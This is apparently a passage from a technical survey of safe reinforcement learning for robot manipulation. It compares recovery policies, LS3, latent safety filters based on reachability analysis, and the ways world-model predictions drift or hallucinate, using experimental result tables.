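LS3 soon became faster than the demonstrations. Soft actor-critic did not learn the task with or without Recovery RL, and LS3 succeeded far more often and had fewer violations than either version. Each method had three runs, and the paper shows the success and violation rates only in a chart. Recovery RL used the settings from the reaching task, and with those settings the recovery policy would hardly ever have taken over.

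The networks received a mask marking the cable's pixels instead of the raw camera image, which made the visual part of the task easier by removing distractions such as lighting and background. If the mask shows only the cable, it also leaves out the obstacle, so the networks must have learned from the data where contact occurs. This can work while the obstacle stays in the same place, but moving it would make both the constraint classifier and the safe set wrong.

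The same concern applies to safe sets more generally, because the robot learns them from its successes with a particular goal and layout. If someone rearranges the blocks, old successes may no longer show that a state is safe. A dynamics model could still help in the new layout, as in the maze experiments by Sobal and colleagues, but the safe set would need new demonstrations or successful attempts.

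### What the ablations show about the design

Training the safe-set classifier without the recursive target made little difference in navigation, slowed learning in reaching and clearly hurt performance in pushing. This fits the target's purpose, since a long task offers more chances to make a mistake after many good steps. The effect in reaching is harder to explain. With γ_S at 0.3, a state one step outside the successful attempts qualifies as safe only after the planner has lowered its threshold three times, from 0.5 to 0.26. The recursion may have helped mainly when the threshold had been lowered, by letting the planner rank unfamiliar states.

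In the pushing task, raising the safe set's threshold generally led to more successes because it kept the robot closer to familiar states. When the threshold was too high, performance suffered because the planner exploited isolated peaks in the classifier's output. A strict threshold leaves only the highest-scoring states, and some of those score high only because the classifier is wrong. A policy can exploit its critic's errors in the same way.

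Without the constraint classifier, the robot had more violations in the pushing task, and a stricter limit on the predicted probability of a violation generally reduced them. Changing the size of the latent state from 32 numbers had no significant effect.

In the pushing task, a planning horizon of three steps worked best. With a horizon of one, the robot learned quickly at first but then stopped improving, because its next state had to be in the safe set and it could hardly try anything new. With a horizon of three, it could leave the safe set for two steps and return on the third, which was enough to keep finding better ways to push.

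With longer horizons, the robot could not complete the task reliably, which Wilcox and colleagues attribute to errors in the dynamics model. A longer horizon lets the robot move further from familiar states, into regions where the model has less data, and requires more predictions in a row. Both effects make the model more likely to predict wrongly that a plan returns to the safe set.

LS3 is particularly sensitive to this because the safe-set condition applies only to the last predicted state, which is usually the least accurate. Recovery RL's planner sums the critic's outputs along the whole path, so the earlier, more reliable predictions also count. This may partly explain why Recovery RL could use a horizon of 10 in its image maze, although that task was also much easier to predict than three blocks on a table.

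LS3 can use such short plans because the value function estimates how long the rest of the task will take, so a plan doesn't need to reach the goal within three steps. But a short horizon also limits how far the robot can stray and still get back. If a block slides further than expected and the nearest familiar state is ten steps away, no three-step plan can reach that state, and the planner has to lower its threshold.

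## Recovery policies trained inside a world model

Planning from images at run time takes thousands of predictions per action. A model-free algorithm can instead learn a recovery policy in a learned simulation, which moves this computation to the training phase. The finished policy then outputs a recovery action in a single pass.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) calls this design a latent safety filter. The learned simulation is a world model, which combines an encoder with a latent dynamics model. Reinforcement learning inside the world model trains a safety value function and a fallback policy, which acts as the recovery policy. At run time, the world model predicts the latent state that the task policy's proposed action would lead to. If the safety value of that state is above a threshold, the robot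 executes the proposed action; otherwise, it executes the fallback policy's action.

The filter needs no demonstrations of recoveries, and it can supervise any task policy, including a person at the controls.

### Recognizing a failure

In simulation, Nakamura and colleagues use a world model whose latent state combines a random part with a memory of 512 numbers that the model updates at every step. The memory can carry information from earlier images, such as how fast a block is tilting. On the real robot, they keep the pretrained image encoder DINOv2 unchanged and train only a transformer that predicts the next image's features from the last three frames and actions.

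A small network, the failure classifier, then gives each latent state a score ℓ(z), which should be positive for safe states and negative for failures. Its training loss is max(0, δ − ℓ) for a safe image and max(0, δ + ℓ) for a failure, where δ is a small positive number. The loss reaches zero once safe images score at least δ and failures at most −δ. For the manipulation tasks, another function maps the scores to between −1 and 1.

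People can label the recordings quickly because they only have to mark the first frame in which the failure is visible. One researcher labelled 1,300 recordings for the real robot in about 2.5 hours, or about seven seconds per recording.

### The reachability equation

The classifier detects only failures that have already happened. To find the states that lead to one, the filter uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, with this equation:

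V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a V(z′)}

z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a. If the predictions are random, the equation uses the average of V(z′). For a model without randomness, V(z) is the lowest score the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If the scores along the safest path are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, and later scores never fall below 0.4, V is 0.4. A negative value means that the system is "doomed to fail despite the best efforts" (*When World Models Lie*, 2026).

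This equation has a drawback for learning, because it can have many solutions. Suppose the robot stands still in a safe state with a score of 1. The equation becomes V = min{1, V}, which holds for any V up to 1. A network that starts with a wrong value of −0.5 there would have no reason to change it. The usual remedy is a discounted form:

V(z) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(z) + γ · min{ℓ(z), max_a V(z′)}

For the robot standing still, the only solution is now V = 1. More generally, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) explains that the discount makes the update a contraction. Each update multiplies the largest possible error by at most γ, so the estimates converge to one answer. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues another step. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the original worst-moment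 value. Nakamura and colleagues set γ to 0.9999.

### How this value differs from a safety critic's

The safety critic in Recovery RL estimates the discounted probability of a violation, whereas the reachability value measures how bad the worst moment will be. Suppose ℓ is the distance in centimetres between the gripper and a fragile object, and the distances along the safest path are 5, 2 and 4. The reachability value is then 2. A critic trained on yes/no labels would output 0, and it would also output 0 if the gripper never came closer than 5 cm.

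Most of this difference disappears when ℓ comes from a classifier instead of a distance. Suppose ℓ is exactly 1 in safe states and −1 in failures. The discounted equation then gives V = −1 for a failure and V = (1 − γ) + γ · E[V(z′)] for a safe state. Substituting V = 1 − 2Q turns the second equation into Q = γ · E[Q(z′)], which is the safety critic's equation for a state without a violation. The reachability value V is therefore a rescaled discounted probability of failure, and a threshold of 0.4 on V corresponds to 0.3 on Q. In practice, the classifier's scores also fall between −1 and 1, so V may still contain some information about near misses.

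The two values still describe different behaviour. Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk of the robot's actual behaviour, including the task policy's later actions. The reachability value assumes the safest possible actions from the next step on, so a state counts as safe as long as failure can still be avoided. This is probably why γ can be so high here, whereas a high γ in Recovery RL made safe and unsafe states hard to tell apart. If a failure is certain to happen in k steps, V is 1 − 2γ^k, which is negative up to almost 7,000 steps in advance with γ at 0.9999, but only one step in advance with γ at 0.65.

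*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (Chen, Francis et al., 2021) compared the reachability update with two ways of training a safety critic on simple systems where the safe states are known. Given the same data, the reachability update was more accurate and learned faster. But the paper's method assumes that the robot can measure its distance to danger, which is more informative than a yes/no label, so the result may not carry over to a filter that relies on a classifier.

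### Why the imagined episodes are short

To train the value function and the fallback policy, the algorithm encodes a random image from the offline data and simulates an episode from there inside the world model. The fallback policy picks actions, the model predicts the resulting latent states, and the classifier scores them. In a simulated car task, Nakamura and colleagues stopped each episode after 25 steps and started the next from another real image.

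They did this because predictions drift. Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so after many steps the latent state may no longer resemble any that the encoder produces from real images. Neither the dynamics model nor the classifier has learned what to output for such states. Every episode starts from a real image because starting from an arbitrary latent vector would cause the same problem immediately.

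The filter can detect danger beyond the 25-step cap, because warnings spread backwards across many separate episodes, as they do in a safety critic. In 25 steps, the car travels 1.25 metres and can turn about 90 degrees, which is enough to practise steering around the obstacle.

A fallback policy trained in the world model has an advantage over one trained directly on logged data because it can try escapes that are missing from the logs. However, the model that predicts the outcomes of these escapes learned from the same logs, so the policy may come to rely on escapes that work only in the model.

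### The simulated car

The car drives at constant speed, can turn left or right, and has to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre. The world model learned from 2,000 recordings of random driving, each up to 100 steps long, with images and the car's heading as input. The task is simple enough to calculate exactly which states are safe.

They then started the car from 250 states in which a perfect controller would avoid the obstacle. The image-based fallback policy kept the car safe in 240 of these trials, compared with 246 for a policy trained on the car's true position and dynamics. Learning from images therefore led to only six more failures. Some of the image-based policy's ten failures may come from the reinforcement learning itself, since the policy with perfect information also failed four times.

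The value function was about as accurate as the one trained on the true state, but it missed fewer unsafe states (about 1%, compared with 5%) and raised more false alarms (in about 3% of safe states, compared with 1%).

Nakamura and colleagues also trained a world model on recordings in which the car only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter marked states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. This error was cautious, but it could have gone the other way, because the training data do not constrain a network's predictions for actions missing from the data. For block lifting, the equivalent would be data in which the gripper never backs away from a stack. The filter might then mark many harmless positions as unsafe and interrupt the task.

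### Lifting a block using camera images

Nakamura and colleagues also adapted the block-lifting task from Recovery RL to use camera images. The robot has to lift a green block from between two red ones, and its inputs are images from two cameras and its joint and gripper positions. It may touch and tilt the red blocks, and a violation occurs only when one tilts more than about 33 degrees, compared with 15 degrees in Recovery RL.

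The experiment compared the filter with SQRL, a safety-critic method from *Learning to be Safe* (2020). Both used the same world model, failure classifier and learning algorithm (DDPG), and both learned from the actions of their own fallback policies, so the experiment mainly compares the two equations. The task policy had already learned with a penalty for toppling blocks. The table gives results from 50 trials per method.

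| Method | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent safety filter had the fewest violations, with 10, but the stricter version of SQRL had only 11. The difference between them in finished tasks is much clearer. The stricter version prevented three more violations than the looser one but left 35 of 50 tasks unfinished.

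Nakamura and colleagues conclude that SQRL is very sensitive to its threshold. This holds in their results, but they report only one threshold for their own filter, 0.4, so the table doesn't show whether the filter is less sensitive. If the classifier's scores were exactly 1 and −1, this threshold would correspond to a risk of 0.3, which is more permissive than either SQRL setting. The filter's lower violation rate would then have to come from more accurate values or better fallback actions. Near misses in the classifier's scores could have helped with both.

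In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the toppled blocks at step 28. No action could have kept them from falling, even at step 14. A useful warning has to come before the action that tips the blocks, so the filter evaluates the predicted next state.

### An open bag of sweets

In the hardware test, a robot arm had to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A simulator for this would need to model the soft bag and the loose sweets inside it, most of which the cameras can't see. The world model learned from 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 lifts without a spill and 150 with one.

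When a person controlled the arm and pulled the closed end of the bag up sharply, the filter stopped the movement. It slowed sideways movements and didn't intervene when the person lifted the bag by its open end.

Nakamura and colleagues then tested two task policies trained on demonstrations. For the weaker one, they had sealed the bag during the demonstrations, so the policy learned to lift it by the wrong end. Without the filter, it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled them in 4 of 15, and in three of those only a single sweet fell out. The better policy dropped one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter.

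The filter also prevented spills when the researchers used Skittles bags of other colours or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose stiffer bags move in ways the dynamics model had no data on. With one of them, the filter intervened before the spill but couldn't prevent it. Even if the encoder recognizes a new bag as a bag, the filter can fail when the dynamics model can't predict how the bag will move.

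### Safe but stuck

These spill counts don't show whether the robot finished lifting the bag. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a later experiment with the same task, using 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to the fallback policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
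| Smaller corrections, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smaller corrections, smooth classifier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill, but the robot lifted the bag no more often than before. If the task policy keeps proposing an unsafe lift, the filter overrides it each time. In Recovery RL, relabelling lets the task policy learn from these overrides, but here the policy stays fixed. Rao and colleagues also criticize switching filters for jerky behaviour when the task policy keeps pushing towards the boundary.

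The alternative filter looks for the smallest correction that is safe enough. It samples up to 7,600 actions from the task policy and the fallback policy, and picks the one closest to the proposed action that satisfies

Q(z,a) − ε ≥ α · (Q(z,π(z)) − ε)

In this case Q is the reachability value of an action, so higher is safer, and π(z) is the fallback action. If α is 0.85, ε is 0.05 and the fallback action has a value of 0.85, any action with a value of at least 0.73 is acceptable. The robot could, for example, slide the bag along the table without lifting it.

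This works only if the values differ between actions. An ordinary classifier's score jumps from safe to unsafe, so almost every action looks equally safe until the last moment. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues added a penalty that makes the score change gradually between safe and failed examples, without more labels. Smaller corrections brought no benefit without this penalty, as the table shows.

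The researchers also had to add imagined episodes in which a task policy chose the actions. A value function that learns only from the fallback policy's actions rarely encounters those a task policy would take, so it may misjudge them. Without the added episodes, the corrections were erratic and the robot spilled sweets in 20% of trials in a separate lifting test. The episodes are easy to generate because they require no real robot, but the designer now needs the task policy in advance, which makes the filter less general.

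Computing time and memory limit how many actions a filter can check. Predicting the next state for ten candidate actions took 41 milliseconds, and predictions for 50 candidates did not fit in a graphics card's 48 gigabytes of memory. Evaluating Q directly, without predicting the next state, took about 10 milliseconds for 7,600 actions. The original filter avoids this problem because it checks only one action per step.

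### When the same action can end differently

The reachability value takes the worst score over time but averages over random outcomes. If safe states score 1 and failures score −1, an otherwise safe action with a 20% chance of toppling a block has a value of about 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. A filter with a threshold of 0 would allow this action and any other action with up to a 50% risk of failure.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) applies a safety filter to a simulated robot that tilts one block so that a second block slides off it onto a third. The sliding block's weight, friction and bounciness vary from trial to trial, and the robot can't observe them. The filter therefore assumes the worst plausible outcome of each action instead of the average. A second network finds this outcome by changing the world model's predictions to lower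 the safety value. To remain plausible, the changed predictions must stay close to the originals and resemble latent states from the training data.

The table gives the share of trials in which a learned task policy failed.

| Physics | No filter | Ordinary filter | Worst-case filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies between trials | 54% | 54% | 19% |
| Always the same | 56% | 39% | 18% |

With varying physics, the ordinary filter made no difference. The worst-case filter also raised the success rate from 44% to 73%, so it didn't prevent failures just by stopping the robot. When Seo and Bajcsy removed the requirement that predictions resemble the training data, the robot never completed the task, because the second network could always find predictions that ended in failure. The worst-case filter helped another task policy less, reducing failures from 42% to 24% under varying physics.

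The worst-case filter did better even with fixed physics, where the same state and action always have the same result. Small differences in a block's angle may be invisible in the images, so the robot still can't be certain what will happen. On a real arm that served a fried egg from a spatula, the worst-case filter reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

### Where the safety labels enter the training

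Mootz and colleagues compared three ways to use the safety labels in the ball maze, where an encoder trained for prediction had left the block out of the latent state. The first uses the labels to train a classifier on a finished world model, the second uses them to help train the world model itself, and the third uses them to train a separate encoder that only the filter uses. Each filter's threshold let through about 2% of dangerous actions.

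| Use of the labels | Safe actions refused | Scene pairs told apart | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a finished world model | 30% | 0% | 39% |
| World model trained with the labels | 32% | 10% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 86% | 72% |

Training the world model with the labels hardly helped, perhaps because predicting the next latent state still dominated what the encoder learned. Nakamura and colleagues used this approach for block lifting, though a toppling block changes the image much more than a stationary obstacle does. With the separate encoder, the robot reached as many goals as with no filter. These results come from a single maze, and Mootz and colleagues trained each of the first two world models only once. A separate encoder also has no dynamics model, so its filter has to evaluate an action directly from the current image.

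### Setting the constraint with an image

An ordinary latent safety filter enforces one constraint, and a new constraint requires a new classifier and more reinforcement learning. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user show the robot an image of what to avoid, such as objects lying in a forbidden part of the table.

AnySafe replaces the classifier's score with the difference between the current latent state and that of the constraint image. During training, any image from the offline data can serve as the constraint, and the value function and fallback policy both take its latent state as an extra input. They train on many constraints, so the robot needs no further training when the user chooses one. Because the difference is graded, the value here measures how close the robot will come to the constraint at its closest.

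Raw latent states worked poorly for this comparison, so Agrawal and colleagues trained a small network, the failure projector, to extract the features that matter for the constraint. In the car task, AnySafe mistook 8% of unsafe states for safe ones with the projector and 48% without it. The fallback policy kept the car safe from 92% of the recoverable starting states, about the same as a filter trained for a single fixed obstacle (91%).

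The user also has to decide what counts as too similar to the image. Conformal calibration sets this threshold from held-out image pairs that people or a simulator have labelled as similar or not, so that the filter recognizes a chosen share of the similar pairs. Raising this share from 90% to 99% made a real robot keep the objects it swept further from the forbidden area. The calibration covers only the similarity measure, so errors in the learned value function can still let the robot come too close.

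In 30 sweeping trials with different constraint images, the objects were too close to the forbidden position in less than 2% of the recorded states. Three filters trained for fixed regions couldn't handle a constraint between two of those regions. But AnySafe needs more detailed labels than an ordinary filter. The projector learned from object positions in 300 recordings, and for toppling blocks, someone would first have to define how similar two half-fallen stacks are. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the constraint resembles an image from the world model's training data, so a user can't forbid a kind of accident that isn't in that data.

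## Three ways latent predictions go wrong in visual manipulation

Planned recovery and latent safety filters both evaluate an action using the latent states a model predicts. Prediction drift is the gap between these predictions and the latent states the encoder later computes from real images. It can build up from many small errors or appear suddenly when the model predicts an event it has no data on. Even a prediction that matches the encoder's output perfectly can be misleading if the latent state leaves out information needed to tell whether the robot is safe.

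### Small errors compound

To predict several steps ahead, a model uses each prediction as the input for the next. Let z_k be the true latent state after k steps and ẑ_k the predicted one. For a given action, f is the true change from one latent state to the next, and f̂ is the model's version of it. The error at the next step then has two parts:

ẑ_{k+1} − z_{k+1} = [f̂(ẑ_k) − f̂(z_k)] + [f̂(z_k) − f(z_k)]

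The right-hand bracket is the error the model makes from a correct starting point. Suppose it is never larger than ε. The left-hand bracket is the effect of the error that already exists. Suppose the model's outputs for two inputs never differ by more than L times the distance between the inputs. If e_k is the size of the error after k steps, then e_{k+1} is at most L · e_k + ε. Starting from a correct latent state, the bound is ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two, and in general

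e_k ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^(k−1)) = ε(L^k − 1)/(L − 1)

If L is 1, the bound is kε. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a more general bound that also covers random transitions. For long predictions, the sensitivity L matters most, as the table shows for ε = 0.05.

| Steps ahead | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 | L = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
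| 10 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 1.3 | 5.7 |
| 15 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 3.6 | 44 |

LS3 plans three steps ahead when pushing blocks, and Recovery RL plans 10 steps ahead in the image maze and 15 in block lifting. Suppose the latent states for a standing block and a toppled one are a distance of 1 apart. With L at 1.2, the bound exceeds this distance at the ninth step, so from then on the model could confuse the two. Even a model accurate enough to halve ε would allow only about three more steps before the bound reached 1.3.

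Recovery RL's planner sums the critic's outputs along the predicted path, so these errors add up too. If the critic's output changes by at most K per unit of latent distance, ten predictions with L = 1.2 can shift the sum by up to 5.3K, and the last three account for about 60% of that. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a similar result for predicted rewards. Errors in the dynamics model can shift the total reward by an amount that grows with the square of the horizon, while the reward model's own errors add up linearly.

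### Contact, hidden objects and soft materials

In free space, a gripper that starts 1 mm too far left ends up about 1 mm too far left, so L is close to 1. Some contacts shrink errors. When two fingers close around a block, they push it to the middle wherever it started.

Other contacts amplify errors, and a recovery policy has to work in these situations. If the gripper passes a block with 1 mm to spare, a 2 mm error determines whether the block stays put or falls. The direction a block turns when pushed depends on whether the push lands just left or just right of its centre. The clearest case is a block balanced on its edge. For a thin block 10 cm tall, the equation of motion gives a growth rate of about 12 per second, so an error in the predicted angle soon more than triples every tenth of a second.

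Hidden objects cause a similar problem. Two scenes may look almost identical even though only one has a second block behind the first. To predict both outcomes correctly, the model has to turn a tiny difference between two latent states into a large one, which requires a large L. If it predicts similar outcomes for both scenes, L stays small but ε grows.

Soft objects can bend in many ways, and small differences matter. For example, a little slack far from the gripper may determine whether a cable catches on an obstacle. LS3 compresses the cable's image into 32 numbers, so it probably loses some of this detail before making its first prediction.

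The bound describes the worst case, and real errors partly cancel. They also depend on how the model represents the world. *SkyJEPA* (2026) found that errors built up more slowly for a quadrotor drone when the model predicted latent states than when it predicted the drone's physical state. A drone in free flight doesn't touch anything, though, so this is weak evidence about handling blocks.

Taking fewer, longer steps also slows the growth of prediction errors. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested this on recordings of a real robot arm. A model with short time steps was more accurate up to one second ahead, but beyond about 1.5 seconds, a single prediction from a model with long steps was better than a chain of short ones. For recovery, however, a long step could skip over a brief collision. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several such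 remedies and concludes that none eliminates compounding errors.

### What replanning repairs

Because model-predictive control starts each new plan from a real image, errors in the robot's estimate of the current situation don't accumulate. But prediction errors still accumulate within each plan. If the robot must look ten steps ahead to see that a retreat leads into a dead end, the tenth prediction is just as unreliable after replanning as before. Replanning also can't undo an irreversible mistake, such as toppling a block.

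*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measures how much replanning helps. The planner had to reach a goal image in 16 simulated manipulation tasks, with 20 episodes per task. In one condition, it received only the first image and then continued from its own predictions. In the other, it received a new image after every step.

| Length of each prediction | Success without new images | Success with replanning |
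|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 23% | 30% |
| 30 steps | 36% | 52% |

Replanning helped in both cases, but more with long predictions, even though the bound allows far more drift over 30 steps than over five. This was because the goal usually lay well beyond five steps, and the planner scored each plan by how close it came to the goal. A useful detour, such as moving the gripper around an object before grasping it, scores poorly until the prediction covers the whole detour. Even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model, success with five-step plans fell from 92% to 41% when the researchers moved the target from five to 20 steps ahead.

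A recovery planner faces a similar trade-off. Its critic is supposed to estimate danger beyond the horizon, so the planner may need less lookahead than one that measures the distance to a goal. The robot depends mostly on the critic when the horizon is short and mostly on the dynamics model when it is long.

Drift also harms some uses of a model more than others. Alrasheed and colleagues found that a model trained on five-step predictions could still rank an expert's actions above slightly altered ones when predicting 30 steps ahead. An error that shifts every plan's score equally doesn't change their ranking, but it can stop a safety alarm from going off, because the alarm compares a single value with a fixed threshold. A planner that chooses well among escapes may therefore still be unreliable at deciding when to escape.

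At run time, a policy trained inside a world model receives a newly encoded image at every step, so its input doesn't drift, but drift does affect its training. Nakamura and colleagues restarted the simulated episodes from real images after 25 steps, which limits the errors in the states the policy trains on. Errors can still accumulate in the value function, because each value is computed from the value of the next predicted state, and an error can pass from one episode to another. The standard bound on the accumulated error is proportional to 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9999, this factor is 10,000, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything useful.

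Longer simulated episodes can still help. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), policies improved as episodes got longer, within the range tested, possibly because longer episodes reached the goal more often and so produced more informative rewards. The quality of the predicted images also depended heavily on the model. Images from one existing design were severely corrupted after 100 steps in all three examples shown, while those from a model trained with a different method were less corrupted.

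Model-free recovery does not predict future states, so it has no drift of this kind. Its critic learns from its own estimate for the next state, but that state comes from the log and γ is usually much lower. With the γ of 0.65 that Recovery RL used in the image maze, an error of at most η in each update can add up to at most about 2.9η. This bound holds only where the critic has data to learn from.

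### Predicting an escape that doesn't exist

The bound assumes that the one-step error never exceeds ε, but nothing ensures this outside the training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* gives an example with a simulated car that has to avoid a round obstacle and a rectangular one. No training recording showed the car entering the rectangle. When the world model was used to predict a drive into it, the predicted images were plausible until the car reached the edge, then showed it jumping to a safe position outside the obstacle.

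Researchers call such predictions hallucinations because they look realistic but don't match what would happen. A filter trained on these predictions learns that driving into the rectangle is safe. The same can happen when the recordings include a danger but contain too few examples of it. Missing data can also make a filter too cautious, as it did for the car whose data contained no right turns. Cautious and optimistic errors have very different consequences once an algorithm searches for the safest action.

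Suppose every one of the 400 candidate plans in the first round of Recovery RL's search would hit something, and the model has a 1% chance of wrongly predicting an escape for each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that it predicts an escape for at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^400, or about 98%. Later rounds concentrate on plans like that one, so the search tends to move towards the error.

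A density model over latent states does not catch this jump. It assigns low values to states unlike those in the training data, but the predicted state after the jump looks normal because the car is on open ground, as in thousands of training images. The data never contained the transition itself, in which a car at the edge of the rectangle steers into it and ends up somewhere else.

The researchers tested this in a version of the car task where the model was trained on 1,000 safe recordings, with no data from the forbidden area. The filter detected 56% of the unsafe states when the density check covered only the predicted latent state, and 87% when it also covered the action. Both versions accepted nearly all the safe states.

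Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a large world model on 200 simulated tasks and concluded that hallucinations occur mainly where data are scarce. They distinguish three kinds, each of which would affect a recovery system differently:

- The encoder and decoder replace an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one. For example, the model rebuilt a new maze with the robot and goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from its training data.
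- The model largely ignores the action. A planner then predicts nearly the same future for every candidate plan and has no basis for choosing between them.
- The prediction becomes physically impossible after several steps, as when the ball in the video game Pong jumps back into play after a point.

The replaced maze is especially worrying for a robot recovering in a rearranged scene, because the error occurs before the model predicts anything. Hansen and Wang found that their own encoder and decoder rebuilt images from unfamiliar tasks much less accurately than images from the training tasks. An existing image encoder, trained on far more varied data, did about equally well on both. After further training that included 50 recordings of each new task, their own encoder and decoder did slightly better than the existing one. All their tasks were simulated, so it is uncertain how well this would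 work with a real camera.

In planned recovery, a hallucinated escape leads the robot to take the first action of a bad plan. The robot replans after each step, so the next image may reveal the mistake in time. But if the false jump is several steps ahead, the earlier predictions can all be accurate, and the error appears only when the robot reaches the obstacle. LS3 is especially vulnerable because a predicted jump to a familiar place satisfies its safe-set condition. Its constraint classifier checks the steps in between, but the jump may skip the states that would show a violation.

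When a policy is trained inside the world model, the search happens during training and the policy learns the error. The value function learns from the same predictions, so it will probably rate the false escape as safe too. *When World Models Lie* describes the result as overconfidence that delays the filter's intervention when the robot most needs it.

Model-free recovery can't rely on an imagined jump, but its critic still has to estimate the value of actions missing from the data. A comparison in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* suggests that these estimates can be just as harmful. A simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without the top block falling off the bottom one. All the filters learned from the same 3,000 recordings, and the researchers tested each from 1,000 starting positions. CQL (conservative Q-learning)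 lowers the critic's value estimates for actions missing from the data, and COMBO is a related method that also trains on predicted transitions.

| Filter | Failed | Pulled out the block safely | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 30% | 68% | 7% |
| CQL | 33% | 63% | 2% |
| COMBO | 41% | 47% | 55% |

The difference in failures between CQL and the latent safety filter is small enough that it could be due to chance. Each prevented at most about a quarter of the failures. COMBO overrode more than half of the actions without preventing any failures overall, so its replacement actions can't have been very good. Being pessimistic about unfamiliar actions is apparently not enough if the robot has no familiar, safe alternative.

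Model-free recovery also makes errors harder to notice. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state, which the robot can compare with a real image one step later. A critic predicts the probability of a violation, and a single outcome is weak evidence about a probability. Suppose the critic puts the risk of an action at 5% and the true risk is 30%. Each such action still has a 70% chance of causing no violation, and the chance of seeing no violations falls below 5% only after nine of them. If the recovery policy takes over, the robot never learns what the original action would have done. It can check whether the critic's estimates are consistent from one step to the next, but estimates that are wrong at both steps can still be consistent.

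### When the camera can't show the danger

More data and a better model can't help if the images lack the information the robot needs. Kim and colleagues divide this problem into two types. In an estimation gap, the robot can't tell whether it is currently violating a constraint. In a prediction gap, it can recognize a violation once it has happened but can't predict it.

The pan of wax over a hotplate is an example of an estimation gap. The constraint is to keep the wax at or below 72°C, and colour images show melting only roughly and with a delay. To measure the gap, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output to predict the safety label, and used it to estimate

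I(Y;X)/H(Y) = 1 − H(Y|X)/H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before looking at the image, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The ratio is the share of the uncertainty that the image removes, which was 22% for colour images and 80% for infrared. Accuracy differed much less, at 87% compared with 97%, because most frames are safe and a classifier can get those right without using the image.

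With colour images alone, the learned safety filter, trained inside the world model, often took over before the wax overheated, but its fallback policy then usually left the pan on the hotplate. This happened because the model predicted violations that didn't happen in 15% of the test sequences, compared with 0.4% when it also had infrared images. In one example, it correctly predicted how the scene would look as the arm lifted the pan, but still classified the result as unsafe. If the model rates lifting the pan as dangerous as leaving it, training gives the policy no incentive to lift it.

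In a simulated version, a vehicle heats up inside a hot area and should leave before it overheats. In the colour images, burn marks become visible only after it has left. The filter trained on these images learned to stop the vehicle inside the hot area, where no damage would be visible. With infrared images, the vehicle accelerated out of the area.

Kim and colleagues then tried a remedy that needs the infrared camera only during training. The encoder received colour images, but the model had to reconstruct both colour and infrared images. The resulting policy lifted the pan in all 20 trials. But the encoder's output still contained little information about the current temperature, and the filter took over earlier and at more varied temperatures than with a real infrared camera. The model had learned that lifting a pan cools the wax, which is enough to choose the right action but not to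 time it.

To study a prediction gap, the researchers had the arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A spill is easy to see once it happens, but the camera can't show whether the bottle has rice in it. A touch sensor on one finger gives some indication.

This experiment used model-predictive shielding, a simpler method than planned recovery. The task policy proposes its next 16 actions, just over a second of movement, and the world model predicts their outcome. If the highest predicted probability of failure is below a threshold, the robot executes the first eight actions and checks again. Otherwise, it switches to the designer's preset fallback, which here was to stop moving. The method needs no safety critic and no search for an escape, but it works only if a safe fallback is always available. Stopping is fine when the robot is holding a bottle in the air, but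 would not help with a block that is already falling.

In 50 pours with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. With the touch sensor, it underestimated the risk this badly only once.

The researchers addressed this with conformal calibration, using the 50 recorded spills to set the threshold so that the shield would let through about 12% of the sequences that cause a spill. The table shows the results of 50 new trials for each combination of bottle and sensors.

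| | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the predicted probability of a spill | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Full bottle: spilled | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle: allowed to pour | 18% | 60% |

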